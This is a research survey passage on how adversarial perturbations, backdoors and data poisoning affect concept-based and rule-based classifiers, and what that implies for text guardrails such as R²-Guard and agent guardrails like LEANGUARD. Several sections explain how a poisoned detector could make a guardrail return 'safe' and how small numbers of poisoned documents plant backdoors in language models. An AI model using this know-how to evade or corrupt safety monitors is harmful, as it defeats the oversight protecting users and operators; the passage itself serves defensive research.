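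A solver-based guardrail's exposure depends on which text it translates. An operator can translate the policy once and have people check the formulas before use. Any error that survives is accidental, but an attacker who discovers it can exploit it until someone corrects the rule. The guardrail also has to translate each user's message as it arrives, with no time for human review, and an attacker can choose every word of that message. Singh, Kim, Moore and their colleagues all measured errors without an adversary, so their results do not establish how often an attacker could make the guardrail mistranslate a message.

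## What happens when attackers target the concepts in vision systems?

Kang and Li attacked R²-Guard mostly with material made for other systems, so their tests reveal little about an attacker who optimises against the detectors and the rules together. Vision researchers have run attacks of this kind. Like R²-Guard, many image classifiers first estimate concepts and then derive an answer from them. Researchers can also calculate which change to an image, within a fixed size limit, does the most damage.

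The best-studied design is the concept bottleneck model. A network g estimates concepts from an image x, and a second stage f predicts the label from those estimates alone, so the output is f(g(x)). For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include wing colour and beak shape, and the label is the species. The second stage corresponds to a guardrail's logical layer, but it is usually a small layer with learned weights instead of written rules. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) point out in *Birds look like cars* that nobody has comprehensively verified the common expectation that such interpretable models are harder to fool.

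### Wrong concepts, same answer

An early systematic study came from Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. Their attacker corrupts the concepts but leaves the answer alone, by looking for an alteration δ that makes g(x + δ) as different as possible from g(x), subject to

label(x + δ) = label(x) and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An erasure attack removes concepts the model had found, an introduction attack adds false ones, and a confounding attack does both. Sinha and colleagues tried the attacks on handwritten digits, on knee X-rays with 10 medical concepts such as bone spurs, and on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. They drew 500 test images from each collection and skipped those the model already got wrong. The table shows how often the erasure attack removed a concept or, for the X-rays, substantially changed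 its value.

| Model and attack | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, attack that ignores concepts | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Joint training | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential training | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid training with attacked images | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The attack works because many combinations of concepts lead to the same label, so an attacker can change the concepts without changing the label. In one X-ray example, the model predicts severe bone spurs that are not there, while its overall grade for the knee stays the same. A doctor who relied on the concepts might order needless treatment. A guardrail's audit record has a similar weakness. The guardrail could correctly block a message but record the wrong category, and the reviewer would then look for the wrong problem.

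The training method also affects how vulnerable the concepts are. In joint training, the concept network learns from both concept labels and errors in the final label, whereas in sequential training it learns only from concept labels. Sinha and colleagues suspect that joint training ties concepts to accidental features that help predict the label, making the concepts easier to manipulate. Sequential training is the closer comparison for R²-Guard, whose detectors learned separately from its rules. Even with sequential training, the attack erased more than half of the bird concepts.

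Their defence, which trains the model on images altered to make its concepts wrong, reduced erasure to between 1% and 23%. The attacker had to keep the label fixed, so the attack accounted for both the concept network and the second stage. But someone attacking a guardrail usually wants to change the verdict, and these results don't measure how hard that is.

### How far away is a wrong answer?

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks that alter the image from attacks that alter the concept scores directly. An attacker who can only submit images cannot set the scores at will, but knowing how far the scores must move to change the answer is still useful.

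Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated this for a model of 15 CUB species with 312 concepts. Its second stage gives each species a weighted sum of the concept scores, and the highest sum wins. If w is a species' list of weights, the shortest move that brings a rival species t level with the correct species y is

distance = (sum for y − sum for t) ÷ ‖w_y − w_t‖

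If y leads by 1 and the two lists of weights are 4 apart, moving the concept values by 0.25 in the right direction is enough to erase the lead. Switching a single concept from fully absent to fully present is a move of 1. Sridhar reports that the average move needed in the ordinary model is only 0.46, so the second stage tolerates little error in the concepts.

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, penalises short distances during training. At the setting Sridhar recommends, the average distance rose to 14.3 while accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. The distance of over 4,200 and the accuracy loss within 2.2% reported in the paper's abstract come from different settings. At the setting with a distance of about 4,250, accuracy was 61.6%.

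Despite its name, the reported measure also cannot be the shortest distance to a wrong answer, because its values run into the thousands. Every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A model that is right 61.6% of the time must give different answers to different images, so every set of scores has another set within 17.7 that produces a different answer.

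Even a correct distance between concept scores would not translate directly into pixels. Let L be the most that the concept network can magnify a change in the image. Sridhar's bound is

change in pixels ≥ change in concepts ÷ L

If training raises the required change in concepts from 0.5 to 5 but also raises L from 1 to 10, the guaranteed change in pixels is still 0.5. Sridhar gives no values for L. The paper shows two altered photographs that fooled the ordinary model but not SPECTRA, but two examples are too few to establish a success rate.

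Sridhar's attacker has more power than a guardrail's attacker because it knows every weight in the second stage and chooses the scores freely. The calculation is most useful for finding weak points in the second stage before anyone attacks the detectors.

### Why a bottleneck can help and hurt

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a bottleneck model with an ordinary network, which Sridhar did not do. Both models were image classifiers built on the same underlying network. The researchers used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture and has its own layer of concepts. Changing the latent code gradually alters many aspects of the picture at once, while changing a concept alters an attribute, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Both classifiers then received the finished picture.

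The attack searched for the most damaging change through the whole chain, from the generator to the final label, so it could exploit the bottleneck model's second stage. The table gives accuracy on generated bird images. The sizes of changes in the two spaces are not comparable, so only the two classifiers in the same row can be compared.

| What the attacker changed | Size of change | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
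|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck helped against changes to the latent code and hurt against changes to the concepts, although the difference for concepts is small enough to be chance. A bottleneck discards whatever its concepts do not describe, so part of a general change to the image does not affect the label. But if the concepts themselves change, the model has no other information to use, whereas an ordinary network can still use other clues. This is consistent with Sridhar's finding that a small change in the concept scores is enough to change the answer.

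The same distinction helps explain an older disagreement. Sinha and colleagues found concept models fragile because they measured whether the concepts stayed correct. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) measured whether the final label stayed correct, and found that a bottleneck helped against weak and moderate attacks. The erasure attacks show that a model can keep the correct label even when its concepts are wrong.

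However, the bottleneck model's advantage against latent changes is not general. When Zhang and colleagues used random changes instead of optimised ones on the birds, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly more often than the ordinary network at every size they tried. With five random concepts flipped, it did so for 80.1% of images, against 77.7% for the ordinary network. Only this difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

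Which model is more robust can depend on the underlying network. In a task with 20 everyday categories, many of them similar, random latent changes altered 8.0% of the ordinary network's answers and 6.1% of the bottleneck model's when both were built on ResNet-50. With DenseNet-161, they altered 6.7% and 10.0%, respectively.

Flipping a concept in this study changes what the picture shows. A bird with different wings may belong to another species, so a classifier that changes its answer has not necessarily made a mistake. The rewritten prompts in Kang and Li's tests had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues took the answer both classifiers agreed on as correct, and they did not test changes to individual pixels.

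### Exact rules, and an attacker who knows them

These bottleneck models learned their second stage. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tested systems with written rules instead, which makes it the closest parallel to a guardrail. The systems used Scallop, a programming language for logical rules that lets a program calculate how a small change in any input would affect the final answer. Training requires this information, and an attacker can use it too. Richards and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the system, including the rules, and compared each hybrid with an ordinary network that had the same neural base.

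The next table gives accuracy before and after the attack. The post-attack figures are calculated from the share of accuracy that Richards and colleagues report as lost. The hybrids in the table considered the three most probable derivations of each answer, and changing that number made no consistent difference to robustness.

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Hybrid, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Hybrid, attacked |
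|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 79.9% | 91.3% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 86.3% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 66.9% | 89.3% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 71.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Leaf species | 86.3% | 81.8% | 34.5% | 24.1% |
| Are two dots connected? (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 73.4% | 20.8% | 0.7% |
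| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |

The hybrids clearly did better at arithmetic and counting. The result for five-digit sums exaggerates the difference, because the ordinary network had never learned the task. Counting is a fairer test, since both systems had almost the same accuracy before the attack. The attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 31 points and the hybrid's by about 9.

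Despite these gains, the rules seem to have passed on the detectors' errors rather than corrected them. On sums of two, three and five digits, the hybrid lost 4.5%, 6.6% and 10.4% of its accuracy under attack. These losses are close to the 4.5%, 6.7% and 11.0% expected if the attacker had an independent 2.3% chance of spoiling each digit and one misread digit always made the sum wrong. The ordinary network did worse because it had to learn addition from examples, so the attacker could disrupt its addition as well as its digit recognition. An exact rule removes that weakness but does not correct errors in its inputs.

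The attack was also fairly weak for handwritten digits. Its budget was 0.03, well below the 0.11 at which Chen and Zhao's classifier for five-digit sums lost more than half its accuracy.

For the CIFAR-10 task, the designers chose as few concepts as possible to tell ten kinds of object apart, and ended up with 11, such as wheels, wings and hooves. In their table of rules, a cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, and a deer differs from a horse only in having antlers. Eight of the ten classes differ from another class by only one concept. If an attacker changes that concept, the result is another permitted combination, so the rules have no contradiction to detect. Under attack, both systems lost almost all their accuracy on this task.

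If the set of concepts were more redundant, some combinations would match no object, and a single error could produce one of them. The system would still have to handle that combination sensibly, and Chen and Zhao designed RNPC to do this.

In the leaf task, the hybrid inferred the species from shape, edge and texture, and lost more accuracy than the ordinary network despite a smaller attack budget (about 0.007). A single network estimated all three attributes and split only at its last layer, so disturbing the shared layers could change all three estimates at once. In the speech task, the hybrid recognised phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and used rules to assemble them into 13 possible words. It again lost more accuracy, but the two systems were trained with different error measures, which may explain part of the gap.

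In the Pathfinder task, the network was supposed to find the dots in a picture and the lines between them, and the rules were supposed to work out whether a path joined the dots. Richards and colleagues inspected the network's output and found that it had instead learned to signal the answer by switching a single "dot" on or off in the same region of every picture. The rules then derived the right answer from this meaningless fact. Under attack, this hybrid lost 99% of its accuracy, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. This may be because a single false fact is easier to change than a whole path, but the study did not test a hybrid that had learned the concepts properly.

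Accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem, since the hybrid was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network before the attack. The problem became visible only because the system produced named intermediate facts that someone could compare with the picture. Explicit concepts offer this advantage only if someone checks them.

The attacker knew the rules in every task, so differences in the attacker's knowledge cannot explain why the hybrids did so well on some tasks and so badly on others. The nature of the task and the quality of the concepts mattered more. Corallo and colleagues similarly conclude that protection against backdoors depends strongly on the task's logic.

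### Traffic-sign rules that act during training

In *NeuroShield*, a system for German traffic signs, Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026) apply rules during training, penalizing the network when its outputs disagree. They introduce the system, however, by describing how a rule that stop signs are red and octagonal could act as a filter for contradictions between detectors, much as in Gürel and colleagues' example.

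The network computes 512 numbers from an image. One small component uses them to choose among 43 signs, and others use them to estimate attributes such as shape, colour and the type of symbol. For a rule A ⇒ B, with A the sign and B the attribute, the basic version of the penalty starts from a truth value:

T = p_B ÷ p_A if p_A > p_B, and T = 1 otherwise

The penalty is −log T. If the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 but "octagon" only 0.3, T is about 0.33 and the penalty is 1.1. If it gives "octagon" at least 0.9, there is no penalty. The final version multiplies the probabilities of all the attributes, with adjustable weights, and compares the product with the probability of the sign.

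Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues tested two standard attacks, each allowed to change a pixel value by at most 8/255. FGSM changes the image in one step, while PGD takes many smaller steps and is usually stronger. They also used both attacks to generate images for training.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
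| FGSM images | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM images and rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| PGD images | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| PGD images and rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

On their own, the rules made the network less accurate under PGD than an ordinary one. Combined with attacked training images, they appear to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The headline gain of about 17 points under PGD comes from comparing the last two rows. The network trained on PGD images without rules is a poor baseline because something went wrong with its training. It identified only 4.5% of unaltered signs, little better than guessing, yet did far better on attacked ones. For the two networks trained on FGSM images, which both work normally, the rules add 7.7 points under PGD and 18.1 under FGSM.

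Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues describe no attack on the attribute estimates or the rules. This omission may not matter much for a network without a filter, because the attacker only has to change the chosen sign. If an operator added the filter, the attacker would also have to make the attributes match the false sign. The sign and its attributes all depend on the same 512 numbers, and the penalty trains them to agree. This could make a fooled network's attributes more consistent with the false sign, and so make the attack harder for a filter to catch. A test that attacked the sign and its attributes together could show whether this happens.

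### Checking one sensor against another

A self-driving car can compare detectors that use different inputs, such as camera images and data from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* examines an attack that shifts a van in the LiDAR data so that it appears much farther away than it is. An older check projects the object's position onto the camera image and measures the overlap. Because objects at different distances can occupy the same part of an image, the attacker can shift an object by more than 40 metres and keep the overlap above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

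The proposed check compares relations between objects instead. A general-purpose vision model lists relations it infers from the image, such as one vehicle being in front of another, and hand-written geometric rules derive a similar list from the LiDAR data. In a simulated street scene, the two lists agreed before the attack but disagreed afterward about the positions of the van and a truck, which exposed the attack.

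This is the kind of cross-check that Gürel and colleagues had in mind, and it worked because the attacker did not alter the camera image. But the attack was designed to pass only the older overlap check. An attacker who knew about the relations could look for a false position that leaves them all unchanged. Such positions probably exist, because terms such as "near" and "in front of" are coarse, but they might be less useful to the attacker.

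The study also presents only one simulated scene in detail and gives no false alarm rate. False alarms could be a problem, since a vision model may list the wrong relations for an ordinary street. The paper acknowledges that noisy or incomplete lists can lead to wrong conclusions.

### From pictures to text

The numbers in this research are its least transferable part. A budget of 8/255 per pixel has no equivalent for paraphrases, and a bird classifier's accuracy under attack does not predict a text guardrail's detection rate. The attacker's options also differ because, unlike a classifier of birds or road signs, a guardrail can conclude that no category applies.

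Many of the hybrids' failures in vision also came from learning concepts from feedback on the final answer. Scallop's networks learned this way, which made the Pathfinder shortcut possible. R²-Guard's detectors are less exposed to this problem because many of their training examples had category labels.

The reason rules helped in some vision tasks and not in others should also apply to text guardrails, because it does not depend on pixels. Exact rules avoid the errors of a learned reasoning step, but they can expose a detector's error only if it leads to a combination the rules forbid. Before running any attack, designers of text guardrails can check how often errors would escape the rules. For each harmful message in a test set, they can change one concept score at a time and count how often the verdict becomes "safe" without breaking a rule. For R²-Guard, they would also need to change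 several scores together, since a single system often supplies all the scores that a rule compares.

Zhang and colleagues' results also resemble those from Kang and Li's attacks. R²-Guard withstood added suffixes, which leave the request in place, but did much worse when a language model rewrote the request. Similarly, the bottleneck model had an advantage when the whole picture changed slightly but not when the attacker changed its attributes. The systems are too different for one result to confirm the other, but the comparison suggests that rewriting is the more important test for a guardrail built on concepts, because it can alter the features that the detectors look for.

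The cross-check between sensors is harder to reproduce in a text guardrail because every detector reads words that the attacker chose, even if the detectors come from different companies. The nearest equivalent to a second sensor is evidence that the attacker did not write, such as the chatbot's reply in PL-Guard or the record of an agent's earlier actions in ShieldAgent. For a refund or a request to see private data, a guardrail could check the account records instead of asking a language model whether the message sounds authorised. Such records help only with stored facts, and nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a story about self-harm is a cry for help.

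## Can intact rules contain a detector that was poisoned in training?

A backdoor planted during training links a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a chosen output, so the attacker does not have to search for a damaging input later. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) warn that standard evaluations can miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. A guardrail's detector with such a backdoor would give low scores to any harmful message that contained the trigger.

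Corallo and colleagues tested whether rules that nobody has tampered with can stop a backdoor from reaching the final answer.

### The same encoder with and without rules

They used DeepProbLog, which connects neural networks to ProbLog, the language in which PL-Guard's rules are written. A network called the encoder estimates a concept from an image, and the rules derive the answer from that concept. For comparison, they trained a plain network with the same encoder but a learned final layer in place of the rules. Both models had the same data and training settings.

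In the addition and multiplication tasks, the model receives a picture of a digit and a separate number from 0 to 9, and returns their sum or product. In the clothing task, it receives a picture of one item and the name of another, and identifies the pictured item. The rules allow only answers that suit the same season as the named item and belong on a different part of the body. In the driving task, the encoder estimates 21 true-or-false concepts from a traffic scene, and the rules use them to determine whether to go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

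The separate number and the named item are the context, which the attacker cannot change. The driving task has no context, so every concept comes from the image.

The attacker supplied 10% of the training examples, with a trigger in each image and a false final answer. Corallo and colleagues tried four published attacks and ran each test with five random seeds. BadNet adds a small patch to the image, WaNet warps it slightly, ReFool imitates a reflection and FTrojan adds a faint pattern across the whole image. The success rate covers only images that the model got right without the trigger and whose correct answer was not the attacker's target. The table gives selected results for BadNet.

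| Task | Attacker's target | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Addition | 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| Clothing | Bag | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing | Ankle boot | 99.9% | 56.7% |
| Driving | Forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving | No action | 99.6% | 99.3% |
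| Driving | Forward and stop | 99.7% | 0.0% |

The rules completely blocked some targets and had no effect on others. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal this difference. In the multiplication task, accuracy stayed above 98% for both models, whatever the target.

DeepProbLog gives an answer y the probability

P(y | x, c) = Σ_z p(z | x) · 1[K(z, c) = y]

Here p(z | x) is the encoder's probability for concept z, and K(z, c) is the answer the rules derive from z and the context c. The last factor is 1 if that answer is y and 0 otherwise. No two digits multiply to 13, so every term for 13 is zero, whatever the encoder's output. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) distinguishes designs that give forbidden outputs zero probability from designs that only make them less probable. R²-Guard's weighted rules are of the second kind.

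The plain network's 59.9% for target 13 is an average of very uneven runs. The standard deviation of 48.9 points is consistent with the attack succeeding almost completely in three runs and failing in two. WaNet and ReFool both reached about 89% on the same target, and DeepProbLog again never returned 13.

In the driving task, the rules blocked "forward and stop" because it is contradictory, but they did not block "no action", although neither output appears in the original driving data. An attacker can therefore target an output that never occurs in practice if the designers did not write the rules to exclude it.

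WaNet and ReFool produced much the same pattern across the four tasks. FTrojan barely worked on the arithmetic tasks even against the plain network, so its low success rates there don't show that the rules stopped the attack.

### Reachability

Corallo and colleagues explain these differences by the reachability of each target, which they calculate without running an attack:

R(t) = max_z Σ_c π(c) · 1[K(z, c) = t]

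Here t is the attacker's target and π(c) is the share of test examples with context c. For a false concept z, the sum gives the share of examples in which the rules would map z to the target. Reachability is the largest such share the attacker could get by choosing a single false concept.

For multiplication, suppose that each context number from 0 to 9 is equally common:

| Target | Best false digit | Context numbers that then give the target | Reachability |
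|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All ten | 1.0 |
| 24 | 3, 4, 6 or 8 | One (for a false 3, only 8) | 0.1 |
| 81 | 9 | One (9) | 0.1 |
| 13 | None | None | 0 |

BadNet's success rates for these targets were 99.9%, 10.0%, 7.3% and 0.0%.

The clothing task lies between these extremes. A bag is compatible with every item except another bag, so its reachability would be 90% if all ten items were equally common. But in the results that Corallo and colleagues break down by context, the named item was a bag in 1,691 of 9,276 examples, which lowers reachability to 81.8%, close to BadNet's success rate of 81.6%. For T-shirts, reachability would be 40% if all items were equally common but is about 60% with the actual mix, and BadNet succeeded 58.8% of the time. An operator who assumed equally common items would therefore have underestimated the risk for T-shirts.

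An average success rate can also hide cases where an attack almost always works. When the target was a T-shirt, the trigger succeeded almost every time if the named item was trousers, sandals, sneakers or a bag, and never with the other six. An attacker who can choose when to use the trigger would therefore succeed far more often than average.

Reachability is an upper bound on the attack's success rate if the trigger makes the encoder output the same concept for every input. Corallo and colleagues state this assumption when deriving the bound but omit it when they later apply it.

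Their own results for the target 24 differ from it. The attack succeeded 13.7% of the time when the context number was 3, 33.1% when it was 4, 36.7% when it was 6 and 14.4% when it was 8. Each context number requires a different false digit (8, 6, 4 and 3 respectively), so the trigger made the encoder output different digits on different images. The four shares add up to about 98%, which suggests that the encoder classified nearly every triggered image as one of these four digits. Overall success stayed near 10% because the encoder never receives the context number and could match it only by chance.

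The bound can fail if the image reveals the context. Suppose half the examples pair a picture of 1 with the number 3, and the other half pair a picture of 2 with the number 8. Reachability is 0.5 because no single false digit gives 24 in more than half the examples. But a trigger that made the encoder read 1 as 8 and 2 as 3 would produce 24 every time. In a real service, what a user writes often reveals something about the account or the task, so an operator should check for such links before treating reachability as a guarantee.

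### When any wrong answer will do

In the untargeted tests, the attacker wanted any wrong answer. The table gives success rates for the plain network first and DeepProbLog second.

| Task | BadNet | WaNet | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98.4% / 92.6% | 55.6% / 86.4% | 82.0% / 83.2% |
| Multiplication | 79.8% / 51.6% | 83.3% / 0.6% | 91.2% / 12.7% |
| Clothing | 99.7% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 73.8% | 97.6% / 76.3% |
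| Driving | 94.6% / 95.7% | 44.1% / 42.9% | 83.2% / 81.5% |

The rules gave little or no protection in the addition and driving tasks, and only partial protection in the clothing task. They gave more protection in multiplication. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the task's many possible answers, which make a consistent false mapping harder to learn.

The arithmetic suggests a more specific reason. The attacker labelled each poisoned example one higher than the correct answer. The encoder can satisfy all but a few of these labels by reading one digit in each sum as one higher than it is, so 5 + 8 = 13 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. The attacked model made exactly this error, and every shifted sum obeys the rules. The same shift generally fails in multiplication. For example, 5 × 8 = 40, but no digit multiplied by 8 gives 41.

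On the addition task, the WaNet attack succeeded much more often against DeepProbLog, the model with rules, than against the plain network (86.4% against 55.6%). The plain network's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points, so it probably failed to learn the trigger in some of them. In preliminary tests with a stronger version of WaNet, the rates were similar, at 85.8% for the plain network and 88.1% for DeepProbLog. The rules may therefore not have made the model much more vulnerable, but they didn't protect it.

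The encoder learned the trigger even when the rules blocked the attack. When Corallo and colleagues plotted its internal representations, the triggered images formed a separate cluster once 1% of the training data carried the trigger, a lower share than in the plain network. The breakdown by context gives more direct evidence. With 0 as the target in the addition task, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time when the context number was 0 and never otherwise. An attacker can therefore control the encoder almost completely even when the overall success rate is low.

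A backdoor that used to be harmless could start to work if an operator later edits the rules or changes which contexts are common.

### "Safe" has to be reachable

Nobody has run this experiment on a text guardrail, but reachability suggests that intact rules would not limit the attack's success if all the concepts come from the message itself. An attacker who wants a harmful message to pass needs the verdict "safe", and the rules have to allow that verdict, or the guardrail would block everything. As in the driving task, some combination of concepts leads to the verdict the attacker wants, such as the one in which every harmful category is false, so reachability is 1.

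An attack with a reachability of 1 can still fail. The attacker has to get poisoned examples into the training data, and in a guardrail like R²-Guard may have to do so for several detectors from different companies, including the one that scores "unsafe" directly. But single models can fail badly. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models that evaluate text, lists a backdoor attack that led to 89% of toxic prompts being misclassified.

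An attacker may also need far less than 10% of the data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. But when the researchers fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Detectors such as LlamaGuard are also fine-tuned language models, so a large clean dataset may protect them less than it appears to.

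### Context the attacker cannot change

Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted context to tasks where every concept comes from one input. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) use "trusted context" to mean information that attackers probably can't influence, such as the user's own request or the time of day, but not an email from a stranger.

Suppose, for example, that a guardrail lets an AI agent pay a refund only if a detector finds the request legitimate and the company's records show a manager's approval. If 20% of requests have a recorded approval, the reachability of "pay" is 0.2. A poisoned detector can make every request look legitimate, but the guardrail still blocks the 80% without a recorded approval. An attacker could look for requests that already have approval, although paying those does less damage.

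In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for agents on this principle. Its rules take their facts from the service's own database and a log of earlier actions, so a message claiming that the customer has agreed has no effect. The guardrail blocks every call that the rules forbid, provided that the facts reflect the true state of the system and every consequential call passes through it. On a set of customer-service tasks, agents without the guardrail made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, while agents with it made none. The share of tasks completed changed little (70.9% against 72.7%).

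In a separate test, the guardrail reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the guardrail could not approve any change to the data in that test, and the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the protection may therefore have come from blocking almost every action that could do harm, including useful ones.

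Designers also have to decide how much context to trust. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a language model writes a policy for each task from trusted context alone, and ordinary code enforces it. Trusting more context allows a more precise policy but gives attackers more places to interfere. Even an email address can be long enough to hide instructions, so a developer might trust only addresses from a monitored domain. For some tasks, trusted context is not enough to write the policy in advance. If a user asks an agent to carry out whatever a manager's email requests, the policy model cannot determine which actions to allow without reading the email.

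Many business rules depend on facts that a service already stores. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 requirements for agents that handle customer service, medical records and in-car controls. They judged that program code could enforce 93 of them (74%), mostly through simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. A language model generated the medical requirements, so the share may differ in practice.

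Other requirements still depend on judgement, such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that terms such as "harmful" and "sensitive" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express. This is the main obstacle for a guardrail on a general chatbot. Trusted context makes a "safe" verdict harder to reach only if the rules require a trusted fact before allowing a message through. Most harmless messages have no such fact behind them, so a strict requirement would block them too.

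### Poisoned concept labels

Corallo and colleagues tested only tasks in which the attacker could alter one image, and in three of the four, the rules also had a context that the attacker could not alter. An attacker who could alter several inputs might be able to make the false concepts consistent with each other. The attacker in these tests also controlled only the final answers in the training data, not labels for the concepts.

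That restriction matters because DeepProbLog's encoder, like Scallop's networks, learns only from the final answers, through the rules. A poisoned example with the impossible answer 13 can't teach it anything, since no digit would make that answer more probable. In R²-Guard, by contrast, a false category label would reach the detector directly, without passing through the rules.

Rules could still help an operator screen the training data. A message labelled both "self-harm" and "safe" breaks the rule self-harm ⇒ unsafe, so a simple program could flag it for review. But an attacker who also controls the category labels can mark the message as belonging to no category, so that its labels break no rule.

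Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, studied an attacker with this extra access by poisoning both the concept labels and the final labels used to train concept bottleneck models. With 10% of the data poisoned, their stronger method produced the target answer in 93.0% of tests on birds and 65.3% on other animals. Accuracy on unaltered bird examples fell from 80.7% to 75.5%.

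These rates are a poor guide to the risk for a guardrail with written rules. Lai and colleagues put the trigger directly into the concept scores by changing 20 of the 116 bird concepts, which they acknowledge a real attacker could not do. The models' second stage had also learned to link those 20 values to the target, which fixed rules would not do. The more relevant danger for a guardrail is a detector that learns to report harmful content as harmless.

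Human inspection may not catch poisoned concepts either. Lai and colleagues showed three computer-vision experts the concept values of 30 poisoned and 30 clean examples. The best expert scored 0.674 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while calling every example poisoned would have scored 0.667. Inputs can be just as hard to check. The backdoors in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) respond to an ordinary concept in a picture, so there is no added patch or pattern for an inspector to find.

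## Can the reasoning step be built to tolerate wrong detector outputs?

When a detector is fooled, the systems described so far either accept the false concept or detect that it conflicts with another, which isn't enough to identify the wrong one. Chen and Zhao designed RNPC, the second version of their road-sign classifier, to give the right answer even when some concepts are false. It uses the same trained networks and probabilistic circuit as the first version but combines their outputs differently.

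### Counting near misses

RNPC uses an idea from error-correcting codes. If all codewords differ from each other in several places, a codeword received with one wrong symbol is still closer to the original than to any other codeword, so the receiver can correct it.

In RNPC, combinations of attributes play the part of codewords. The designer lists the combinations that are common enough in the data and assigns each to its most probable class. The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ, and d is the smallest distance between any two that belong to different classes. The number of errors RNPC can correct, called the radius, is

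r = ⌊(d − 1) ÷ 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A distance of 3 gives a radius of 1, and a distance of 5 gives a radius of 2. RNPC counts every unlisted combination within r changes of a class as part of that class's neighbourhood. No combination can belong to two neighbourhoods, because the two classes would then be at most 2r changes apart, which is less than d.

For an image x, the score of a sign y is a sum over all classes c:

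score(y) = Σ_c P(neighbourhood of c | x) · Σ_{a in c} P(y | a)

The attribute networks supply the probability of each neighbourhood, and the circuit supplies P(y | a) as in the original version. RNPC then divides the scores by their total so that they sum to 1.

Chen and Zhao illustrate the benefit with the no-entry sign, whose attributes are red, circle and slash. If an attack makes the colour network output blue, most of the probability moves to the combination blue, circle and slash. The original version then uses the circuit's estimate of how likely this unfamiliar combination is to be a no-entry sign, which may be very low. RNPC instead assigns the combination's probability to the no-entry sign because only one attribute differs.

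Suppose there is only one other sign, a blue square with an arrow, so d is 3 and r is 1. Each network gives one value a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and an attack swaps the two probabilities.

| Attributes attacked | Probability near the no-entry sign | Probability near the other sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Colour | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Colour and shape | 0.17 | 0.83 |

RNPC still chooses the no-entry sign when the colour is attacked. If the circuit gives the combination of blue, circle and slash a 0.2 chance of being a no-entry sign, the original version scores the correct sign at no more than 0.41 and gets it wrong. But RNPC works like a majority vote in this small case, so when two attributes are false, it "corrects" the remaining true one and is confidently wrong.

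### What RNPC achieved

Chen and Zhao tested RNPC on sums of three and five digits, traffic signs, and synthetic photographs of faces. The attacker had full knowledge of the attribute networks and altered each image to make them predict chosen attributes incorrectly.

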